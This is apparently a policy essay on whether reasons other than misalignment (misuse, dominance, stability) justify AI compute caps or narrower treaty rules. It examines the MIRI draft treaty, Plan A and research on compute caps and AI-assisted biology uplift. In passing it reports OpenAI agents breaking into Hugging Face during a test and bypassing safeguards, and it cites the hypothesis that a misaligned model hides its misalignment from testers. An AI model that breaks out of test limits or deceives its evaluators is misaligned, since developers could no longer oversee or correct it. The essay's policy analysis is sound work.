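# Do reasons other than misalignment support the same AI treaty? Matching misuse, dominance and stability to compute caps or narrower rules

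## The question, the three reasons and the available instruments

An AI treaty is an agreement between states about which AI systems they and their companies may build, or how anyone may use them. No treaty in force limits how capable AI may become, but researchers have drafted some that would. The strictest drafts would cap the computing power used to create new systems and forbid some lines of research. The drafters want these limits mainly because they fear AI that humans cannot control. Some add that people without that fear also have reason to support the limits, which would make other AI-related disasters less likely. If so, a treaty could attract governments that would never join out of fear of uncontrollable AI. Otherwise, a drafter who relies on this argument will lose those governments to a less demanding rule.

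*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt, for decades if necessary, progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit research group, published the draft in November. Scher and colleagues are mainly motivated by misalignment, meaning AI that does not pursue what people intend. But they argue that a halt would also help against war, mass unemployment and misuse, so "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment".

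Scher and colleagues call a halt the only acceptable mitigation against an AI takeover, but they make a weaker claim about the other dangers. Against those they call it an effective tool, which leaves open whether something less drastic would do, and they think humanity could probably survive them. They also acknowledge that under a halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. A government that fears extinction may consider these drawbacks small, but one that fears terrorists using chatbots has to compare them with the burden of safeguarding the chatbots.

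Scher and colleagues have another argument for such a government. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they write, leaders would probably want at least years to deal with misuse, concentrated power and unemployment. How strong this argument is depends on whether anyone would use the time well.

### Alignment, and the stipulation of obedient AI

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or operators intend. To assess the other reasons for a treaty on their own, suppose that researchers have achieved alignment and every AI system does what its operator wants. The operator need not be the company that built the system, so a model copied by a thief would do what the thief wants.

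Present systems do not fully meet the condition. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The argument is still worth having because a treaty needs the signatures of governments that disagree about alignment, and each will sign for its own reasons.

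That disagreement appears in the two governments whose consent matters most. President Trump opposes a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners centre on financial stability and misuse by malign actors, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), which urges the two sides to add loss of control to the agenda. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why the Chinese state, which is so ready to suppress potential harms, is not already trying to slow AI research.

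Many people worry about how fast AI is developing, and their reasons vary. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) describes acquaintances who know little of the AI safety literature but want a slowdown for "prosaic reasons" such as lost jobs. The same post cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. Someone can hold that view without supporting a treaty, let alone a particular one.

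Pessimists about alignment also take the supposition seriously. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi argues that trying to build a superintelligence makes little sense if nobody can say what to do even with an aligned one.

### Training, running and publishing a model

The instruments available to a treaty act at different points in an AI system's life. A current system consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. There may be hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the automated process that adjusts the weights, using huge numbers of examples, until the system performs well. Inference is the use of the finished system, such as when a chatbot answers a question by running new calculations with its trained weights.

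Training and inference can happen in different places. In ChinaTalk's *AI compute 101*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, gives the example of voice assistants, which learn from millions of hours of speech, usually in data centres, and can then run on a smartphone. ChatGPT needs large data centres for inference as well, because so many people use it.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and about 30 models had exceeded that amount by 2025. The draft would prohibit any run above 10²⁴, a tenth as much, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

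FLOP are a rough guide to what a model can do, and the relationship changes as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and a few months later the requirement would fall below the level at which the draft requires any approval. This is why they want to restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs.

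An open-weight model is a model whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a user who alters the model may remove the developer's safeguards. Such models are in wide commercial use. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an analyst's finding that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter is only one part of the market.

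A limit on training takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Once the model exists, a government has to watch the people who run it, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than limits on training. This is part of their case for acting early.

### Three reasons that survive obedience

The misuse reason is the worry that people will use obedient AI for mass harm. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) gives the example of an individual who uses a model to engineer a dangerous pathogen, "regardless of whether that individual lives in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". The harm in that case is mass death, and in the essay's other example it is the failure of power grids and hospital networks. In both, the person responsible could not have caused the harm without AI.

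In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the host of the blog Noahpinion says he thinks AI may well kill most people on Earth through engineered viruses. He suggests that it may be "a secondary question" whether a nihilist, a cult or a rogue AI agent releases them. The difference matters a good deal when choosing a rule, because identity checks and refusals can keep a cultist from using an obedient model but offer much less protection against a model pursuing its own goals.

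Dominance is the worry that one state, company or small group will use obedient AI to gain power that nobody can check. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that did just what its owners wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology, with little public oversight. The predicted harm is rule without consent, enforced through surveillance and propaganda and possibly permanent. Rulers have always had to deal with soldiers and officials who sometimes refuse orders, and obedient AI would remove that obstacle, so good alignment makes the danger worse. People who are hopeful about alignment can therefore share this worry. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names excessive concentration of power alongside loss of control as a major risk.

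The stability reason concerns what states do before anyone has won the AI race. A nuclear power might learn that a rival is months away from an AI system that could find and disable its missiles. It could attack the rival's data centres now, or wait and lose its deterrent. The harm is a war between great powers, which could start even if the rival never meant to use the system. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the winner of an AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds the risk that states will try to sabotage each other's systems and deploy their own first.

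The stipulation that AI systems are obedient removes one danger that critics of an AI race often cite, which is that hurried developers will skimp on alignment. Developers in a hurry may still skimp on security against theft or on testing for misuse, and frightened governments may still attack first.

A treaty would have to change something different for each reason. Misuse depends on whether a dangerous capability reaches people who would do harm with it, regardless of who leads the field. Dominance depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. Stability depends largely on what each side believes about that gap and how long it has to react. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends choosing the policy lever that fits the "harm structure" of the risk, and the same advice applies to a treaty. For example, a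 cap that holds everyone to the same limit might keep new weapons from terrorists but do nothing about an existing gap.

Josefely's longer list of worries includes data-centre emissions and lost jobs. These matter to voters, but a government can do a fair amount about them at home through taxes, permits and income support, so they make a less direct case for an international limit.

### Instruments, from most to least restrictive

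Development limits are rules on what anyone may build or research. The bluntest is a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP used to develop a model or on the chips that one party may hold or run. Other examples are research bans and limits on the pace of progress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Development limits restrict harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, because they apply before anyone knows what a model will be good for.

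An export control restricts what a state's own people may sell or give to foreigners, but lets development at home continue at full speed. It can cover chips, the machines that make them, model weights or access to a running model. Controls on AI began with hardware, but they had come close to licensing software by July 2026, when, according to MacCarthy, US authorities were using them to decide which American models the public could have, which only approved users could have, and which nobody could have.

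Use-based rules govern what people may do with AI, who may do it and with what safeguards, without restricting development. In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military uses. Even MIRI's path to a halt starts with a use-based rule, a joint commitment by the two countries not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

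Access-sharing lets other states or the public use advanced models or computing power they do not own. There is demand for it because computing capacity is concentrated in a few places. The Korea Times puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, and proposes that middle powers pool their capacity. Scher and colleagues would offer access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, as an inducement to join the coalition they propose.

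Defensive investment restricts nobody and funds measures that make an attack fail or help society recover from one, such as better software security or faster vaccines. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, classify this as "resilience" and favour measures that are worth having even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Some of it needs no government action. After the OpenAI incidents, several US banks separated their AI agents from critical systems and reduced the agents' credentials, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The banks were guarding against misbehaving agents, but tightly limiting credentials also hampers a criminal who gains control of an obedient agent.

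The instruments are ordered, from caps to defence, by how much AI development each one prevents. This order is a poor guide to how intrusive they are. For example, a use-based rule that required every owner of an open-weight model to report how they used it would intrude on more people than a cap on a few dozen giant training runs.

### Who has to be bound

Every instrument can in principle be adopted through a binding global treaty, by a smaller coalition or in the law of one country, so choosing an instrument does not settle how many states must adopt it. For example, a global treaty could bind states never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon, which would be a use-based rule in the strongest legal form. The United States could also cap training compute by statute without the agreement of other states.

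People who discuss treaties often treat the choice of instrument and the choice of form as one, perhaps because MIRI's draft pairs the most restrictive instrument with the widest form. Scher and colleagues pair them because a single holdout can undo the agreement if misaligned superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Without the fear of misalignment, the need for global reach has to be argued separately for each of the other reasons.

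The six-month figure is open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. A slower leader gives them less to copy, and the article concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This is more reassuring about who stays ahead than about misuse, because a terrorist could also use a model from the second-place laboratory.

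National rules already exist, and they can spread to other countries. China requires AI models to be registered and tested, which did not dramatically slow innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for starting a development limit as domestic regulation and then trying to extend it internationally.

Governments also have to choose how much to promise each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two views of the current US–China dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo expects no arms control from the dialogue and hopes for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines.

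The more a state gives up, the more it needs to know that the other side has done the same. When asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, an old problem in diplomacy in which two rivals may both gain from an agreement but still refuse it because neither can tell whether the other will keep its word. A compute cap between rivals faces this problem, but spending on vaccines or software repairs does not, since it protects the country that pays for it whatever its rival does.

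## Testing the clauses of treaties written against misaligned AI

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulating those that take more than 10²¹. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so governments would have had to shut down existing models over the limit, including GPT-4. Miotti expected states to lower both thresholds as training methods improved, and the treaty called for a review conference in Geneva at least once a year. The preamble mentions human misuse as well as uncontrolled AI, but the treaty applies the same two thresholds to both.

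Scher and colleagues chose the same ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, two years later. At the rate of progress they cite, that much computation in 2025 could train a model roughly as capable as one that would have needed nine times as much in 2023, so the same cap was already looser. Their draft is much longer than Miotti's, and many of the extra clauses are meant to detect cheating.

### Training and chips in the MIRI draft

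The draft's first article bars every party from developing artificial superintelligence, which a later article defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot apply that definition to a model that hasn't been built yet, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. A company that exceeded them only to make a better translation program could not use that purpose as a defence.

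A developer planning a training run between the draft's two thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to report its plans in advance, hand over its training code and open its data to the coalition's technical body, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. It could also authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

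The draft treats existing models more leniently than Miotti did. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling, and many were open-weight. The draft lets these models stay in use but limits further training on each to 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather have limited models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the ceiling a little below the computation used to train strong models of August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They thought this ceiling was safe with the methods of the time and left some margin for better methods.

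A limit on FLOP is only useful if someone can find out who is computing. The draft measures hardware in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. The threshold is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the treaty's FLOP limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster could therefore reach 10²² FLOP, where a run needs approval, in about a week, but would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, where runs are forbidden. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

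Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely. The difficulty is finding the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can locate data centres with 10,000 or more H100s by their size and power consumption, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is well below that. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

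Inspectors at the sites would have to tell training from inference. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with 2025 methods, so an operator with slow cables could serve an existing model but not train a new one. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

This system depends on inference being fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research very much. That judgement should be rechecked for newer models, because a model that can do AI research might help its owner get around the training limit while appearing to answer ordinary questions.

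### Research, enforcement and duration

The research clause covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which no party could fund, teach, publish or host. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it made AI more capable in general. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

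An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The two would have to rely heavily on spying on each other, and the draft bars them from interfering with this spying.

States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement would not have made that promise. The reason for these powers is again the danger from a single holdout,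 and Scher and colleagues want the threat written into the treaty because they expect an explicit threat to deter better.

The agreement has no end date. A party could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

### Plan A, a different treaty from the same fear

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, also fears misaligned AI but recommends something else. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses the plan with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He thinks humans are more likely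 than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. He and his co-authors give a plan of this kind a 5–20% chance of being adopted.

Both governments would forbid what Kokotajlo calls intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and capability rises extremely fast. Each would regulate its own companies and verify what the other's were doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, explains how the limit would move in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). From the early 2030s, the two countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems, under guard, to work on alignment. If that work failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

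The companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train frontier models, though their customers' conversations would stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* states the benefit in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also help companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which Kokotajlo wants because he also fears an AI monopoly.

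The plan creates a risk because the world would go on building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The proposed remedy is a way to destroy whatever was built after the deal. Each side might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or each might build in a third country where its rival could destroy the data centres without starting a war. In Kokotajlo's example, the Americans build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada.

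The MIRI draft would make it an offence to publish a much more efficient way to train AI, whereas Plan A would forbid a frontier company from keeping such a method secret. A critic who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks openness could be fatal, because someone might publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, making limits on large data centres useless. Defenders replied that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries, that most of them depend on large amounts of compute, and that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

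Another commenter in the same discussion asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results from everyone else. Both governments would then know about the efficient method and could each use it in secret. Keeping the method from the public may stop a lone fanatic but does little to make the two governments trust each other.

The designs also differ in how long they have to last. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because treaties decay. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last US–Russian treaty on strategic arms expired in 2026. Either side might also have hidden a small share of its chips, and hardware and methods keep improving. Alexander thinks governments could stop that improvement completely only by authoritarian-seeming means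 or by slowing the whole economy. Scher and colleagues expect to need much more time and accept the research ban to get it.

Plan A's details are tentative, even for those who proposed it. In the discussion of the announcement, one co-author says that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the same scenario, might be better. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the accumulated data centres "dry tinder" because a government that broke the deal could quickly turn them to AI research. The same document suggests a version that would limit compute and focus less on algorithms.

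A government convinced that misaligned AI might kill everyone would still not know which treaty to sign. It would have to decide how long an agreement between rivals can last, how likely an efficient new method is, and whether secret research is more dangerous than open research. The choice would also matter to people who support a treaty for other reasons. Plan A would do little to reassure someone who wanted a halt to protect jobs, since in its scenario only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by 2036–37.

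### Targets and remedies

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes two aims that people often conflate when discussing how to control dangerous AI. With a fixed-capability target, a government tries to keep certain actors from obtaining a particular level of ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, however cheap it becomes. With a frontier target, a government is concerned only with the most advanced systems at any given time.

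The two aims might lead to the same FLOP threshold when a treaty is signed, but the threshold would have to move in opposite directions afterwards. A regulator targeting a fixed capability has to keep lowering the threshold as methods improve, so it will regulate universities and small firms first and perhaps eventually owners of home computers. A regulator targeting the frontier has to raise the threshold as the leading models grow, or it will supervise more and more models that are no longer relevant to its aim. If it does raise the threshold, it may never deal with more than a handful of companies.

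The MIRI draft aims to prevent a fixed level of capability, an AI that could destroy humanity. Under Plan A, the capability ceiling rises for some years, and during that time the agreement mostly restrains those at the front. Once the ceiling stops at the level of top experts, the two governments must also contain a fixed capability, and they face the same problem of falling costs as under the MIRI draft.

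*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, offers a broader way to match dangers with remedies. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and humanity cannot put a ball back. He says "by default" because the outcome depends on how the world is organised. At present, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every attempt at mass destruction, and they have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would use almost any weapon.

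One danger Bostrom describes is that mass destruction becomes easy. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Deterrence would not stop someone willing to die, so the remedy is preventive policing, or catching people before they act. Another danger arises when powerful states have the means of destruction and a reason to use them first, for instance if a surprise attack would disarm the enemy. The remedy is global governance strong enough to keep states from attacking each other, since better policing of citizens would not help. He also recommends global governance when very many people each have a reason to do a little damage and the total is ruinous, as with an extreme form of global warming.

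Bostrom also considers technologies that cause a catastrophe by accident because of a property nobody knew about. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Looking for bad intentions would not reveal this kind of risk, because nobody involved intends harm.

The misuse reason fits easy destruction, and the stability reason fits the incentive to strike first. Misaligned AI is closest to the accident, except that what is hidden may include a goal of the AI's own. Dominance fits less well, and stronger policing could make dominance a worse problem by giving a government the means to watch everyone, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. His scheme is also too general for a drafter, who needs to know what the preventive police should prevent. The treaty would differ greatly depending on whether they inspect data centres, screen orders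 for synthetic DNA or watch what people ask a chatbot.

### Six questions for each clause

One reason may support a clause well and another poorly, so judging a whole treaty at once is rarely useful. A drafter can be more exact by asking the following questions about one clause and one reason at a time.

1. What causes the harm: a fixed capability, the frontier, the gap between parties or the speed of change? If the cause is a gap, an equal limit for everyone may not close it. If it is speed, slower progress to the same destination may be enough.

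2. Does the harm arise at training or at use? If a model is dangerous only in certain hands, a government can allow the training and control access, provided it can prevent theft. If the model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, controls on access come too late.

3. Who must be bound? It may be one company, the few states with advanced AI or everybody. The answer depends on whether a party outside the rule could cause the whole harm alone.

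4. For how long? Some harms last only until hospitals or software engineers have prepared for them. Others remain for as long as the technology exists.

5. Can compliance be seen? Other parties can find a large data centre from its power consumption. They have a much harder time detecting an idea, or a file on a laptop.

6. Would a less restrictive rule remove the same harm? If it would, the stricter clause needs some other reason to support it. The comparison should include the burden on privacy as well as the loss of useful AI.

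### The research ban under the pessimist reason

The research ban is a good clause to test first, because Scher and colleagues themselves call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They make an exception because they think a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

A fixed capability causes this harm, so a FLOP cap has to keep up as the compute needed to reach that capability falls. Governments could lower the cap regularly, as Miotti proposed, or stop the research that reduces the compute needed. Scher and colleagues object to relying on a falling cap because it would eventually require monitoring home computers, which they think is wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself, so an annual review might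 come too late. Their draft lets the head of the technical body tighten thresholds immediately for thirty days, but that only helps if the body learns of the new method before somebody uses it.

The harm can arise before anyone releases the model, since a misaligned system might act against its developers during testing. Research comes even earlier, and although a method does no harm by itself, once published it cannot be withdrawn, and any developer with enough chips can try it.

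The ban has to bind everyone. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but people generally credit it with keeping the number down. Scher and colleagues do not think an AI agreement could survive even one such failure. They cannot say how long the ban must last, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

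The ban does worst on compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But the drafters concede that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware might escape notice, and under the pessimist reason one undetected success could be fatal. The ban therefore offers delay more than safety, though the delay could be long because would-be violators would be deprived of funding, colleagues and published results.

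Two premises explain why the drafters accept a rule that is so broad and still has gaps. The first is that one failure anywhere is irreversible. If a misaligned system could do serious damage but people could shut it down and recover, governments could treat AI like aviation, letting engineers experiment, investigating crashes and tightening the rules after each one. Some people would die who might have lived under a ban, as happens with most technologies, but few governments would forbid a whole field of research for that reason.

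The second premise is that nobody can tell beforehand which model is dangerous. If a reliable test existed, regulators could forbid only the models that failed it, and researchers could publish methods that made safe models cheaper. Without such a test, the drafters have to restrict everything that might lead to a dangerous model. If either premise were false, a less restrictive rule would probably be enough.

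The two premises together are not enough to justify a ban on publication. Plan A also warns of an irreversible failure that nobody sees coming, yet it would make companies publish. The case for a ban also depends on believing that a method efficient enough to escape any limit on data centres is a serious prospect, and that secrecy would delay it by more than openness would help alignment research. Someone who doubts either of these claims can reject the clause and still be as pessimistic as anyone at MIRI.

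Obedient AI changes the second premise in particular. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo worries that a clever misaligned system might notice its own misalignment and hide it from testers until it no longer needed to. An obedient system would not hide anything from a developer who wanted to know, so the developer could train the model in a secure building, examine it there and only then decide who should have it. Testers might still miss some capabilities, since people sometimes find new ways of prompting an old model that make it perform much better. Thieves might also take the weights before the tests were finished. But better tests and better security would reduce both problems without a ban on research.

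Even if AI systems are obedient, a given capability gets cheaper to develop over time. A method that lets a small laboratory train a useful model this year may let a terrorist group train a dangerous one a few years later, and the group will have no interest in testing it for safety.

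## If the worry is misuse: limiting training or limiting use

Before an AI model can help a terrorist, somebody has to train it, and the terrorist has to run a copy or get access to one that someone else runs. A government could intervene at either point. The best argument for a cap on training is that training is much easier to monitor than use.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train but can run on only a few. A data centre large enough for training is hard to hide, while a few chips would fit in a garage. Barnett works at MIRI, and the plan he analyses is based on the draft by Scher and colleagues.

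A trained model is also easy to copy and hard to get rid of. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Developers normally make many copies during training, because they spread the work over many chips and regularly save the model's current state. A company that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a foreign inspector, and an employee might have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

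If a dangerous model exists, governments have to extend their controls from the large clusters that could train it to the small ones that could run it. Inspectors would need to register those clusters and check what each was used for. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult and that never training the model would cost far less, an argument that does not depend on misalignment.

How much proof of deletion matters depends on whom a government fears. Washington needs proof that Beijing has deleted a model if it fears what Beijing will do with it, but a copy in a well-guarded Chinese data centre does little harm if the fear is terrorists. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept considerably less assurance. A government concerned only with misuse might accept less, because the danger grows with the number of people who can use the model.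 Published weights are harder to control, since thousands of people may download them before anyone notices a problem.

### How falling costs undo a cap

To prevent misuse, a cap has to keep a fixed level of capability from people who would misuse it, but the computation needed to reach any given level keeps falling. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first took *C* FLOP will fit under a cap of *K* FLOP after log(*C*/*K*) ÷ log(*r*) years.

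Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, to train the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. The table gives results for yearly falls of threefold, sixfold and sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in FLOP required | Time until the model fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until it fits under 10²² FLOP | Extra time from making a cap ten times stricter |
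|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 7 months |

Under a simple cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, any company could lawfully train the model after one to four years. The MIRI draft would still require official approval until the compute needed to train it fell below 10²² FLOP, which gives governments roughly another one to four years.

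A terrorist group would not apply for approval, so its limit is how much computation it can hide. The 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared could perform 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. The capability in the example would come within the group's reach after 6.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at the fastest. Few terrorists could manage the training themselves, but they would not have to if a small company or a university had done it and published the result.

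Governments could keep tightening the cap, but each tenfold cut adds only a fixed amount of time. Barnett writes that controls based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model.

These rates of progress come from years when researchers could investigate and publish whatever they liked, with more chips every year. A cap might slow progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. To gauge the effect, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements in training methods used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. He then asked which ones researchers could still have developed under various caps.

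About half of the 36 algorithmic advances would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine required almost no computation. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one eight-chip machine, which is 1/250 of the amount at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Barnett concludes that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

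Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and work inside companies that do not publish, so research used more computation than they show, but researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress somewhat. But Barnett's total covers all the experiments in a paper, whereas the MIRI ceiling applies to each training run, so a laboratory could stay under the ceiling while doing much more research than the total suggests.

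In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The risk of misuse therefore supports a lasting compute cap only if it also supports those restrictions, which depends on how much AI helps an attacker.

### AI assistance in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves virology techniques in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group got any instruction beyond safety training and a short course on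 using language models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The experiment's core tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all of them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. Among AI users, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and AI users outnumbered the others at almost every intermediate step. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

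The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old, and the participants may not have used them fully (40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture). In other respects the trial was easier than an attack. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials without arousing suspicion and combine the steps, whereas the participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately.

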